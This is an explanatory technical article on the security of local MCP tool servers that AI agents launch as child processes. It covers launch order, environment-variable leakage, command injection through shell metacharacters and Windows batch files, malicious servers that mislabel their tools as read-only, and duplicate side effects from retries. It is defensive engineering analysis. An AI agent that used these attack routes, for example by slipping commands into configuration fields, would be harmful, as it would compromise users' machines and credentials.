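# Security of tool-integration protocols for AI agents that run local commands

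## How an AI agent connects to tools on the same computer

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as editing files or querying a database, as well as to write text. It takes these actions through tools, many of which are ordinary programs on the user's own machine. For example, a programmer might want a coding assistant on a laptop to look things up in a local database. The programmer adds a few lines naming a command to the assistant's configuration file. When the assistant next starts, it runs the command, which starts a small database program that the assistant can then use to query the database.

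The main standard for this arrangement is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. MCP specifies the format of messages between an AI application and its tools, but it does not control what the command in the configuration file does. The assistant has to run the command before it can tell whether the command started a tool or something else.

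### The configuration entry

For the database example, the entry might look like this. The notation is JSON, a plain-text format for structured data.

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "team-notes": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/notes-database", "/home/ana/notes.db"],
      "env": { "NOTES_API_KEY": "..." }
    }
  }
}
```

The name "team-notes" is only a label. The computer runs the launch command, which consists of `command` and its arguments (`args`). Here the program is `npx`, which comes with the JavaScript runtime Node.js. It downloads a package if the machine doesn't already have it, then runs it. The `-y` argument approves the installation in advance. A short entry like this one can therefore bring in code that nobody at that computer has ever looked at. The last argument specifies which database file to open. The `env` section contains environment variables,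 which are named values that a program receives when it starts. One of them here holds the key to an online service.

The package above is invented, but the Model Context Protocol project's guide to local servers has an entry in the same format for a program that reads and writes files, and another that includes a key for a web search service. The guide uses Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application. After saving the file, the user restarts the application, which then starts the program every time it opens.

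### Host, client and server

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host is the AI application that the person uses, and a server is a program that offers tools. Inside the host, a separate client manages the connection to each server. MCP's *Architecture overview* uses Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, as an example of a host. The editor creates one client when it connects to a server for Sentry, an error-tracking service, and a second when it also connects to a local file server.

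In MCP, a server can be a program on the same computer as the host, although most people take the word to mean a remote machine. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of research on MCP security, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) repeat a warning that confusing local programs with remote servers gives people dangerous misconceptions about privileges. Adding a local server means installing software, and someone who thinks of it as something like bookmarking a website will not take the care that installing software requires.

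Each tool on a server has a name, a description and a list of the inputs it takes. The host gathers these from all its servers and gives them to the language model. When the model picks a tool, the host sends the call through the right client to the right server and adds the result to the conversation. The model only produces the request, and the server's code accesses the database.

### Messages over standard input and output

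When one program starts another, the second is called a child process of the first. Every process has a channel for reading, called standard input, and a channel for writing, called standard output. In a terminal window, these connect to the keyboard and the screen, but a parent program can instead connect its child's channels to itself and exchange text with it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification defines a stdio transport in which the client launches the server as a child process, writes requests to its standard input and reads replies from its standard output. Each message takes up exactly one line. The server may write log messages to standard error, which the client may ignore.

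The messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention by which one program calls a function in another by sending it structured text. A request to the database server could look like this, with line breaks added for legibility:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_notes",
    "arguments": { "text": "invoice" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
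      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    }
  }
}
```

And the reply:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [ { "type": "text", "text": "2 notes mention an invoice." } ]
  }
}
```

All the messages share one channel, so the reply repeats the request's number, 7, to let the client match the two. The `_meta` field holds the protocol version and the optional features the client supports.

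A server may write only valid MCP messages to its standard output. This rule applies only to that channel. The message format does not restrict what a process does with the disk or the network, so a server could follow the rule while copying the user's files to a remote computer.

The message format doesn't depend on the client starting the server. The specification allows the same one-line messages to be sent over other channels, such as a network connection to a program that is already running. Only the parts about starting, logging, stopping and restarting would need to change. When the client starts the server, the user doesn't have to start it by hand or choose a network port, but this is a feature of one transport, and a tool protocol could do without it.

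### The HTTP transport

MCP's other standard transport is Streamable HTTP, whose specification describes the server as an independent process that can handle many clients at once. Somebody else has usually started the server already, often in a data centre. The client sends each message to the server's single web address as an HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser makes when a person submits a form. The server replies with one JSON object or a stream of messages ending in the result. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* of transports, messages mean the same thing on both transports.

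The client therefore needs an address instead of the command that a stdio client needs. A wrong or hostile address is still dangerous, because the host may send private data to an untrusted server and feed that server's text to the model. But unlike connecting over stdio, connecting to an address does not by itself run a new program on the user's computer.

Like stdio, HTTP has security risks. When an HTTP server runs on the user's own machine, other programs there may be able to reach it. Websites may also reach it through DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes where a domain name points so that a visitor's browser sends requests to the visitor's own computer. HTTP servers must check where each request came from, and local ones should accept connections only from the same machine. For tools meant to run locally, the Model Context Protocol project's security guidance recommends stdio,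 because only the client that started the server can communicate with it through that channel. Stdio therefore protects a running server rather well against outsiders, but its weak point is when the client starts the server.

### What the user's account allows

On desktop operating systems, a program's permissions depend largely on the account it runs under. A child process normally runs under the same account as its parent, so a local server can do more or less what the user can. According to the Model Context Protocol guide, the file server can perform any file operation that the user could perform by hand.

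A program running under a programmer's ordinary account can do serious harm without an administrator's password. It can usually read source code, private documents, the keys that log in to other machines (SSH keys) and the tokens that give access to cloud services. An attacker who steals a token can use it to do damage far beyond the laptop. The program can also read the configuration file. If a user has stored one server's key there under `env`, a second server running under the same account can normally read it, even if the first server has no flaw.

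The guide's file server takes a list of directories as arguments and limits itself to those directories. The list is just text passed to the program at startup, so only the program's own code enforces the limit, not the operating system. A malicious server could ignore the list, and a bug might let a server access files outside it.

Approval prompts have a similar gap. In the guide, Claude Desktop asks for the user's approval before Claude carries out each file operation. These prompts cover the calls that the model makes through the host, but not what the server's code does on its own before the first call or between calls.

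Gaire and colleagues write that MCP turns the language model into a component with "shell-level privileges", meaning the powers of a person typing commands into a terminal. This can overstate what the model can do, since a model whose only tool searches notes can only search notes. The description is about right for the server, the program that provides the tool, because it can do anything the account permits unless something such as a sandbox restricts it. Reviewing the tool list therefore gives a fair idea of what the model can do but very little idea of what the server can do.

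Harm doesn't require an attacker, either. The project's security guidance counts bugs in legitimate servers among the possible causes of irrecoverable data loss.

### From a desktop feature to a common standard

The designers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) first had local servers in mind, which an AI application starts by running a command. Remote servers came later. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the November 2024 announcement, presented the standard as a replacement for the separate connector that every data source had needed. Anthropic released the specification with a collection of ready-made servers and support for local servers in Claude Desktop. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who had tried MCP before the release, counted 13 example servers in a piece also titled *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Willison's favourite let Claude read and write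 a SQLite database, a database kept in a single file on the user's computer. Willison found editing the configuration file by hand "pretty clunky", and noted that the only way to try MCP was to run servers on one's own machine. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, also describes the original design as one AI application exchanging messages with one local process.

Anthropic's competitors quickly adopted the standard. OpenAI added MCP to its toolkit for building agents in March 2025 and planned to add it to ChatGPT's desktop application next, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). Neowin reported soon afterwards that Google planned to support it in the Gemini models.

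On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit organisation that also looks after the Linux kernel (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund. By then the protocol had more than 10,000 active public servers. The donation changed little about who decides the protocol's rules, because the project's existing maintainers, who take proposals from the community, kept control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

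The latest MCP revision is named for its date, 2026-07-28. On the day of its release, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, up from 97 million the previous December. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and the figures don't separate local servers from remote ones. They show that MCP is widely used in the industry, but not how many people run local servers on their computers.

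The revision made the protocol stateless. Previously, a client and server began each session with an exchange called `initialize`, in which they agreed on the version and available features, and both stored the result until the session ended. This worked well on a laptop but badly for a company running many copies of a remote server, because, as Jaiswal explains, each client had to keep returning to the copy that held its session. Now every request includes its own version and feature list, as in the example above, so any copy can answer. If a server needs to keep track of something across calls, such as a shopping basket, it can issue an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in the next call.

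Much less has changed for local servers. The client still starts the server as a child process, and that process still runs with the user's privileges. A client can ask the server which versions it supports before sending anything else, but the server is already running by then. "Stateless" describes only the messages. Changes that a server makes to the computer, such as deleting a file, persist from one request to the next.

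Editors also start local programs under protocols other than MCP. Those that use the Language Server Protocol, a standard for features such as code completion, commonly run the language server as a local process. The Eclipse Foundation's *Language Server Protocol* describes an early version that already used standard input and output. Under the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, the editor launches the agent itself. In Pydantic's instructions for the Zed editor, the user fills in the same three fields: a command, its arguments and its environment variables.

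## What runs when a client starts a local server

To start a local server, a client reads the configuration entry, turns it into process parameters, asks the operating system to start the program, and then sends the program a first message. The program is therefore running before the client has any evidence that it is an MCP server.

The official Python and TypeScript software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build MCP clients and servers, both follow this order. They differ in details that affect security, and in one mode the TypeScript SDK runs the command twice for a single connection.

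### From the configuration entry to a running program

Hosts store their server entries in different places. The tutorial in Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK* registers one weather server with three hosts. Visual Studio Code reads `.vscode/mcp.json` in the project folder, the code editor Cursor reads `.cursor/mcp.json`, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, takes the command in a terminal. All three get the same program name and arguments. Visual Studio Code's entry also has a `type` field set to `stdio`, but this is only an unverified claim by whoever wrote the file.

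The client builds its parameters from the entry: the program, its arguments, its environment variables and the working directory it starts in. Model Context Protocol's *client/stdio* documents that the TypeScript SDK adds a setting for standard error and a limit on message size, which is 10 MB by default.

If the entry doesn't set a working directory, the child process inherits the client's. The tutorial's launch command is `npx tsx src/index.ts`, where `tsx` is a tool that runs TypeScript files and `src/index.ts` is a path relative to the working directory. Visual Studio Code runs the command from the top folder of the project, so an identical entry in another project runs a different file.

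In the Python SDK, a function called `stdio_client` does the rest. Simplified, with the names changed for legibility, it and the code that calls it work like this:

```python
program = find_program(entry.command)
variables = safe_defaults() + entry.env
process = start(program, entry.args, variables, entry.folder)
connect_pipes(process)        # the program is already running here
send_first_message(process)
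```

The Model Context Protocol project's documentation for the function lists two errors that can stop it before the program starts. One means that the operating system could not start the program, and the other means that the parameters were malformed because they contained a NUL byte, which operating systems use to mark the end of a piece of text. Neither involves any check of what the program does. The TypeScript SDK's `connect()` also starts the command before it performs the opening exchange of messages. If `connect()` fails with the error `ENOENT`, the usual cause is that no program of that name is on the machine's search path, in which case nothing has run.

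Once the program has started, it and the client run at the same time. The client writes its first message to the pipe connected to the program's standard input, and the operating system holds the text there until the program reads it, which may never happen. For example, if a programmer pastes the path of a backup script into the `command` field by mistake, the script copies its files, prints "Backup complete" and exits. The client receives a line that isn't a valid MCP message, then finds the channel closed, and reports a failed connection after the backup has already run.

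Genuine servers also run code before they receive the first message. When the tutorial's weather server is started by hand in a terminal, it loads its libraries and runs its startup code with no client present, then prints that it is running and waits for input. A database server might create its file during startup, and another server might log in to an online service.

### Direct execution and the shell

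A program can start another program in two ways. With direct execution, it gives the operating system the program to run and a separate list of arguments. Or it can pass a line of text to a shell, the program that interprets what people type in a terminal. A shell treats certain characters, called metacharacters, as instructions. A semicolon ends one command and begins another, a `>` sends output to a file, and a `$` inserts the value of a variable.

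The SDKs start the server program directly, not through a shell. An older version of the TypeScript SDK sets `shell` to false when it starts the child process, and one of the SDK's tests checks for that setting. The server directory Glama has the test, as well as a copy of the code in *Codebase MCP*. The Python SDK also keeps the program separate from its arguments, and its Windows code passes them as a list.

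If the notes database is called `notes; drafts.db`, direct execution passes the whole name to the server as one argument, including the semicolon and space. If the client instead pasted the name unquoted into a shell command, the shell would end the first command at the semicolon and try to run `drafts.db` as a second. Direct execution rules out this kind of accident, as well as attacks that hide a command inside a value meant to be data. This protection is useful when a host inserts a value such as a project's folder name into the arguments.

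Setting `shell: false` doesn't help if the program itself is harmful, or if a harmless program gets a harmful argument. A command that deletes files, followed by the path of the user's home folder, contains no metacharacters, and the operating system will run it as written. The entry can also name a shell as its program and supply a line of text as the argument. The client then starts that shell directly, and the shell interprets the metacharacters in the text. Interpreters such as Python and Node.js can also run code given as an argument. Because `shell: false` doesn't limit what the command can be, it doesn't stop an outsider who can fill in the `command` field, as in the vulnerabilities that the security company OX Security found.

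Because `npx` is a program name rather than a full path, the system searches the folders listed in the `PATH` environment variable and runs the first match. Two computers with the same configuration file can therefore run different programs, and one computer can run a different program if its `PATH` changes.

### Which environment variables the child inherits

By default, operating systems give a child process a copy of all its parent's environment variables, where programmers often keep secrets. Someone who starts a coding assistant from a terminal may have a cloud access token set in that terminal, and every local server the assistant starts would automatically receive the token.

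The Python and TypeScript SDKs both start from a short list of environment variables. On Linux and macOS, the list is `HOME`, `LOGNAME`, `PATH`, `SHELL`, `TERM` and `USER`. The Windows list is longer and includes the locations of system and application folders. The Python SDK then adds the variables under `env` in the server's configuration entry, which override any defaults of the same name. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for TypeScript, however, the default list applies only when the entry has no `env` of its own. The Python code also skips any value that begins with `()`. Bash exports functions in that form, and a 2014 flaw known as Shellshock let attackers run commands by hiding them in such values.

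Until a patch in August 2026, however, the third-party library mcp-use passed the full parent environment to any stdio server whose entry set variables explicitly, according to mcp-use's *CLI, stdio, and scaffold fixes* (2026). A user who set one key for a server could therefore also expose every other key in that environment to it.

The short list keeps secrets from leaking by accident, for instance through a server's crash report. It protects much less against a malicious server. `HOME` gives the location of the user's files, which the server can open because it runs under the user's account, and many tools store their tokens in files there. On Linux, a process can usually also read the environment of other processes under the same account, including the host that started it.

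### Windows

On Linux and macOS, `npx` is an executable file. On Windows it is `npx.cmd`, a batch file (a text file of shell commands), so a client that asks Windows to start `npx` without the extension may not find it.

The Python SDK solves this by looking for the bare name first, then trying it with `.cmd`, `.bat`, `.exe` and `.ps1` in that order, as the source in Model Context Protocol's *utilities* shows. The TypeScript SDK uses a library called cross-spawn instead of Node.js's built-in function. According to the cross-spawn documentation in Chromium's copy of the library, the built-in function on Windows ignores the system's list of file endings that count as programs, has trouble with spaces in commands, and can fail on arguments that contain quotation marks or parentheses.

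Direct execution also gives less protection when the command is a batch file, because Windows runs batch files through its own shell, `cmd.exe`, even when the calling program specifies no shell. Characters such as `&` and `%` can then act as instructions again unless the caller escapes them (marks them as plain text). cross-spawn escapes them, but Python's standard library does not do so for batch files, so a client that builds arguments from untrusted text is at greater risk of command injection on Windows than elsewhere.

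The Python SDK starts the child process without a console window, so the user sees nothing when the command runs. After the program has started, the SDK places it in a Job Object, a Windows feature that groups a process with its children so that the client can end them all together. If the program launches a child of its own before it joins the group, that child stays outside the group. A comment in the source describes the fix, which is to create the process suspended, add it to the group and then let it run. The SDK's developers have deferred this change and may make it if the delay causes problems.

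### Launchers that download and run

Many entries start the server through a launcher, such as `npx` in the database example. `uvx`, part of the tool uv, is the equivalent for Python packages.

When the client first launches the database server, it starts `npx`, which finds no local copy of the package and downloads it and its dependencies from the online registry. The package manager may also run the package's install hooks, which are scripts that run during installation. `npx` then starts the server program, which takes over the pipes to the client and reads the message waiting there. Starting this one program may therefore run code from several authors before the server first replies, much of it just downloaded.

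`uvx` installs each package in its own environment, which prevents conflicts with the libraries of other Python projects. This isolation can mislead people, because the program can still read the user's documents and use the network.

Because the launcher chooses the code at launch time, the same command can run different code on different days. A harmless case of this occurred with the Python SDK's commands `mcp dev` and `mcp install`, which run a server through `uv run --with` and so build a fresh environment each time. In version 1, the commands didn't specify which version of the SDK to install. Model Context Protocol's *Migration Guide* explains that uv therefore fetched the newest stable release instead of the one the programmer had installed. While version 2 was still in testing, a programmer who had written a server for it got an environment with version 1, where the server could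 not load. Both commands now request the exact version the programmer is running. Most configuration entries that use a launcher can likewise pin the version of the server's own package.

### The `initialize` handshake and the version probe

The client tries to identify the server only after starting it. In the `initialize` handshake, used up to the protocol revision of 25 November 2025, the client proposed a protocol version, the server replied with the version it would use, and the client confirmed. The client could request a list of tools only after this handshake.

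The revision of 28 July 2026 replaces the handshake with a request called `server/discover` (Model Context Protocol, 2026, list of changes). The server replies with the versions it supports, its features and its identity. Every server must support the request, but a client may skip it and go straight to a tool call. If the server doesn't support the version named in that call, it returns an error listing the versions it does support, and the client can retry with one of those.

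`server/discover` is more important when a client has to work with both old and new servers. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) calls servers that expect the `initialize` handshake "legacy" and those that follow the new revision "modern". Over HTTP, the status code and body of a rejected request help the client tell them apart. Stdio has no status codes, so the client should send `server/discover` first, as a version probe. If the server replies with a valid result or an error that only a modern server would send, the client continues with the new protocol. If the client gets any other error, or no reply within a time limit, it falls back to `initialize`.

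The specification recommends the probe even to clients that support only the new version. Some legacy servers don't check whether a handshake has taken place, so they would run a tool call sent without one, under the old rules. If a client's first message were a request to delete a record, a server the client doesn't properly support might delete it. If the client sends the probe first, the mismatch produces an error before any tool runs.

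The probe does not distinguish MCP servers from other programs, however. Even a correct reply shows only that the program can write MCP messages. Because legacy servers react to unknown requests in many ways, the specification forbids clients to look for one particular error code, and clients treat any program that doesn't give a recognisably modern reply as a legacy server. A client that probes the backup script from earlier will therefore take it for a legacy server, try `initialize`, and only then give up. A client can also mistake a modern server for an unresponsive legacy one if `npx` is still downloading it when the probe times out.

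The SDKs have different defaults. Python's high-level `Client` has probed automatically since version 2, which came out on the same day as the new specification (Real Python, 2026). The Ruby client also probes by default. The TypeScript SDK still opens with `initialize` unless the programmer sets the mode to `auto` or pins a version.

The two main SDKs handle a pinned protocol version differently. In TypeScript, a client pinned to 2026-07-28 sends the probe and refuses to connect if the server doesn't offer that version. In Python, according to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* for that SDK, a pinned client sends nothing, assumes the version, and immediately treats the connection as open. Over stdio, a pinned Python client could therefore treat itself as connected to the backup script and get an error only when it tried to use a tool.

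### When one connection runs the command twice

In `auto` mode, the TypeScript SDK first starts a sibling process, a separate child built from the same parameters as the session's process, and sends the `server/discover` probe to it. The SDK discards everything the sibling writes to standard error. After determining the kind of server, it ends the sibling and runs the command again for the real session. A pinned client does the same.

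The TypeScript client uses a second process because some stdio servers exit as soon as they receive any request before `initialize`. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* for TypeScript gives servers built with rmcp, the official Rust SDK, as an example. If the client had only one process, the probe would end it and leave nothing to fall back to. With a second process, the client can take the exit as a sign that the server is a legacy one. An earlier version of that documentation, from the SDK's beta period, described the fallback as happening on the same stream, so the developers seem to have added the second process later. The Python documentation doesn't mention a second process. If the Python client probes its only process, a server that exits on the probe would be gone before the client could try the handshake.

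To see the effect, take a small server that adds a line to a file when it starts:

```js
import { appendFileSync } from 'node:fs';

appendFileSync('/home/ana/starts.log', 'started\n');
serveStdio(createServer);
```

The last line, which uses the TypeScript SDK's standard function for stdio servers, lets the program accept both the old handshake and the new requests. The line before it runs without waiting for any message. Starting from an empty file, one successful connection from a TypeScript client leaves this many lines:

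| How the client connects | Lines in the file |
| --- | --- |
| Default mode (`initialize`, no probe) | 1 |
| `auto` | 2 |
| Pinned to 2026-07-28 | 2 |
| `auto`, with the result of an earlier probe supplied | 1 |
| `auto`, with a custom or modified stdio transport | 1 |

The last two rows are exceptions to the sibling rule. A host that knows whether a server is modern or legacy can tell the client, which then skips the probe. The specification allows hosts to keep the result across restarts as long as the configuration stays the same. Over ten connections, the default mode would add ten lines, `auto` twenty, and `auto` with a saved result eleven, because only the first connection needs the extra process. A saved result can go out of date. If a modern server has become a legacy one, the first request fails visibly, but if a legacy server has been upgraded, the client may keep using the old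 protocol without anyone noticing. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* lets the host decide when to check again.

The other exception is clients whose programmers write their own stdio transport or build on the SDK's class. These clients probe the only server process they have, which avoids the second run. But the original problem returns, because the connection is lost if the server exits on the probe.

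The extra run is harmless for many servers. Creating a folder only if it is missing, for example, is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Adding a line to a file or sending a "server started" message to a team chat is not idempotent. The SDK discards the first run's error output, so that output can't help someone investigate why one connection produced two messages. With a launcher, the first run also performs any initial download, so the launcher's warnings about the package can be lost in the same way.

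The backup script would also run twice. The SDK would treat the sibling process's exit as a sign of a legacy server, start the script again for the session, and report an error only when `initialize` failed.

The SDK's documentation advises against making `auto` the default in command-line tools that start a new server on every use, because a legacy server that doesn't reply delays each connection for the full time limit, and every connection requires an extra process. The documentation doesn't mention startup code that has effects outside the program, which is arguably a better reason for caution.

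Even in default mode, a server's author can't count on startup code running exactly once per connection. The Model Context Protocol specification says that a client should restart a stdio server that exits unexpectedly, and each restart would add another line to the file.

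## What remains after an error message

When a launch or a tool call fails, the client can report only what happened to the connection. The program's file changes, network requests and child processes don't pass through the client, so the error contains no record of them. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes this problem at launch, where the error arrives after the command has run. A user who sees "connection failed", corrects a typing mistake and tries again may repeat part of the job.

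### Failed launches

| What went wrong | What the client reports | What may already have happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program not found | An error from the operating system, such as `ENOENT` | Generally nothing |
| Program ran and exited | A closed connection | Everything the program does, from start to finish |
| Program ran but never answered | A timeout | Downloads, startup code and any work still in progress |
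| Program wrote something other than protocol messages | A parsing error, often followed by a timeout or a closed connection | Everything before that output, and anything the program does next |
| Versions did not match | An error listing the supported versions, or a failed connection | Downloads and startup code, but normally no tool calls |

Only the first row generally means that nothing ran, and only if the "not found" error comes from the operating system. If the entry uses `npx` and the package name is misspelled, the operating system finds and runs `npx`. `npx` then contacts the online registry, fails to find the package, prints its own "not found" message and exits. That launch belongs in the second row.

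A program that exits early may already have made lasting changes. Suppose a new release of the notes server converts the database to a new format when it starts, then exits because its API key is missing. The user sees a closed connection and correctly adds the key. But the database is already in the new format, and the old release may no longer be able to open it.

A closed connection doesn't prove that the program has exited, either. If the Python SDK can't write to the server's standard input, it closes the session so that no request waits forever. According to a comment in the Model Context Protocol project's source code, the server may still be running at that point.

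A program that doesn't respond could be downloading a package, waiting for a password that nobody can type, or running a job unrelated to MCP. The client can't tell these cases apart because it receives no response in any of them. If it stops waiting and kills the process, it may interrupt the program halfway through writing a file.

Unexpected output is ambiguous as well. When the Python SDK can't parse a line, it passes the error to the host and continues reading, so a genuine server that prints a stray log message can still connect, and the error is harmless. If the program is a backup script instead, the client logs the same kind of error while the script keeps copying files.

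A version mismatch error (-32022) at least shows that the program can write MCP messages. The program's startup code has already run by the time it sends this error, though normally no tool has.

The best clues are often in the server's standard error output, if the client has kept it. Claude Desktop on macOS keeps its logs in `~/Library/Logs/Claude`, according to the Model Context Protocol debugging guide. The guide also warns that a server's working directory may be undefined, for example `/` on macOS. Files left over from a failed launch may therefore be outside the project folder.

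### Errors from a tool call

Once a server is connected, a tool call can fail in two ways. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes protocol errors, which mostly concern the request itself, from tool execution errors, which the server reports inside an ordinary result. Calling a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error, while a rejected date or a failed call to an online service produces an execution error.

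Suppose the notes server has a tool that saves a note and emails it to a colleague:

```python
def share_note(text, address):
    database.add(text)
    mail.send(address, text)   # fails if the mail service is down
    return "Shared."
```

If the mail service is down, the client receives something like this:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 8,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "isError": true,
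    "content": [ { "type": "text", "text": "Mail service unavailable." } ]
  }
}
```

A `resultType` of `complete` means that the server has finished with the request, even if the tool failed. For example, a tool might save a note to a database and then fail to send an email. The specification recommends giving execution errors to the language model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. That works well for a badly formatted date, but in this case a second call would add a second copy of the note.

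A tool may have acted before the server returns a protocol error, because the category includes general server errors, which can happen at any point in the work. In version 1 of the Python SDK, a server built on the low-level interface turned any exception in a tool into an execution error. In version 2, the same exception becomes a protocol error unless the programmer catches it, according to the Model Context Protocol migration guide. Typical clients raise an exception when they receive a protocol error, so the model no longer sees the error text. Servers built on the SDK's high-level interface still return most such failures as execution errors.

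The form of an MCP error depends partly on which library the server's author used. MCP has no standard field for how much of its work a tool finished before it failed, so a careful author would put this in the error text. "Note saved, email not sent" gives the model a much better chance of choosing the right next step than "Mail service unavailable".

### Timeouts and cancellation

The client generates a timeout error itself, based on its own clock. The Python SDK, for example, raises error -32001 with the message "Request 'tools/call' timed out", in the same exception type it uses for errors from the server. The Model Context Protocol specification doesn't assign codes to local errors like this one, and it calls for making them impossible to mistake for errors from the other side. It is wrong to treat -32001 as the server's report of a failed action, because the server may still complete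 the action.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a client that reaches its time limit should cancel the request and stop waiting. Over stdio, it sends a message with the request's number:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/cancelled",
  "params": { "requestId": 8, "reason": "Timed out" } }
```

When a server receives a cancellation message, it should stop work and free the resources it was using. It may ignore the message if it has already finished, doesn't recognise the request, or can't cancel that kind of work. Cancellation doesn't undo changes the tool has already made. If `share_note` has saved the note when the message arrives, the note stays in the database.

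Version 1 of the Python SDK sends no cancellation message when a request times out, so the server continues work that no client is waiting for. Version 2 sends the message, and the server's SDK interrupts the tool. The interruption probably has little effect on tools written as ordinary synchronous functions, because version 2 runs them in separate threads and Python has no safe way to stop a thread from outside. Model Context Protocol's *What's new in v2* describes version 2 as the stable line, but the project still patches version 1, and programs that depend on version 1 still don't send the message.

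Cancelling a request also hides what the tool did. Over stdio, an MCP server must not send any further messages about a cancelled request, so the client can't tell whether the tool never started, stopped halfway or finished. The Agent Client Protocol (2026), by contrast, allows a cancelled request to return a valid partial result or a standard "Request Cancelled" error. A partial result can show how far the work got, which helps with cleanup. An MCP client has to find out another way, for instance by searching the notes for the text it tried to save.

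Over HTTP, the client cancels a request by closing the response stream, and the Model Context Protocol specification requires the server to treat the closed stream as a cancellation. A lost Wi-Fi connection can therefore cancel a request that the user wanted to finish.

### The "destructive" and "idempotent" hints

A server can attach annotations that describe each tool's behaviour. `destructiveHint` indicates whether a tool's changes may be destructive rather than purely additive. `idempotentHint` indicates whether a client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments. A post about these annotations lists "safe to retry on failure" as what a true `idempotentHint` allows (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

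By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can change things, may be destructive and is not safe to repeat. But many servers have no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

The values are also only claims by the server. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and still delete files when the model calls it. When the project was considering annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The specification kept the annotations but requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The C# SDK documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is close to Hosmer's position and states that clients should never base decisions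 about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

Even when a tool's author sets `destructiveHint` honestly, it doesn't show whether the user can undo the tool's action. An email tool only adds a message to someone's inbox, so its author could reasonably set the hint to false, yet the user can't take the message back. A tool that overwrites a file is destructive, but a user with a copy can restore the file.

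The "idempotent" hint is reliable only if nothing else changes between attempts. Deleting `report.txt` twice normally has the same effect as deleting it once. But if the first call succeeds, its reply never arrives, and the user then saves a new `report.txt`, a retry deletes the new file.

Annotations apply to individual tools, so they don't cover what the server does when it launches. A server whose tools are all read-only can still send a message or convert a database each time it starts.

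### Restarting the server and retrying the request

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a client restart a stdio server that exits unexpectedly. Any requests in progress "are simply lost", and the client can retry them with the new process. Retries are possible because the protocol is stateless, but they can repeat actions that were already completed. If the old process emailed a note to Ben just before it crashed, the new process may have no record of this and could send the note again.

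The client can't determine from the crash whether the action happened. If the client doesn't retry, the action may never happen, but a retry may make it happen twice. Engineers call these policies "at most once" and "at least once". At least once is clearly better for a search of the notes, but for a payment, most people would rather have an error and a chance to check.

A simple model shows how often duplicates occur. Suppose every attempt performs the action, but its reply fails to arrive with probability *q*, independently of the other attempts. The client makes up to *r* retries. It always makes the first attempt, makes a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on. The expected number of executions is therefore:

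```text
1 + q + q^2 + ... + q^r  =  (1 - q^(r+1)) / (1 - q)
```

With *q* = 0.1 and *r* = 3, the average is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 1.111, so a thousand intended emails would become about 1,111. One call in ten would send at least one duplicate, and one in ten thousand would send four emails and still end in an error. With *q* = 0.5, the average rises to 1.875.

Assuming that failures are independent is often too optimistic. If a bug crashes the server whenever it formats the reply to a particular request, each retry of that request performs the action and loses the reply again. Suppose a tenth of requests always trigger the bug and the rest never do. The first attempt still fails 10% of the time, but requests now run an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times, and every affected request runs four times.

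Each restart also runs the startup code again. The server from the previous section adds a line to `starts.log` whenever it starts. If it crashes on a request and on all three retries, it will have started four times and written four lines. If the client restarts it after the last crash, it writes a fifth. If the startup code also posts a message to a team chat, the team gets five messages because of one failed request.

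The specification doesn't limit the number of restarts or require a pause between them. It also doesn't specify whether a program that exits before ever answering counts as a server that exited unexpectedly. A client that applied the rule to the mistakenly configured backup script could run the backup in a loop. It would be safer to restart only programs that have already replied correctly, and to stop after a few failures. The Python SDK's stdio code reports the closed connection and lets the host decide whether to restart the program.

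The specification advises clients not to tie a stdio process to a single task or conversation, so one process may be handling requests from several when it crashes. The client may then have to decide which of the lost requests are safe to repeat.

Retries have also become more important over HTTP. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the 2026-07-28 revision removed the feature that let a client reconnect to a broken stream and receive the messages it had missed. The client must now resend the request under a new ID, which asks the server to do the work again.

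The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) points out that idempotency is "not directly enforced by MCP" and that programmers may overlook it. The agency published this guidance in May, before the new revision, but the point still holds. JSON-RPC's request numbers don't enforce idempotency either, because they don't detect repeated actions.

### Which side effects can be reversed

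How much a duplicate or abandoned action matters depends on whether anyone can reverse it.

| Kind of side effect | Examples | What the user can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible locally | A changed file with a copy; a new note in the database | Restore the copy or delete the note |
| Persistent until found | A scheduled job; an edited configuration file; a detached process | Find it, remove it and check what it has done since |
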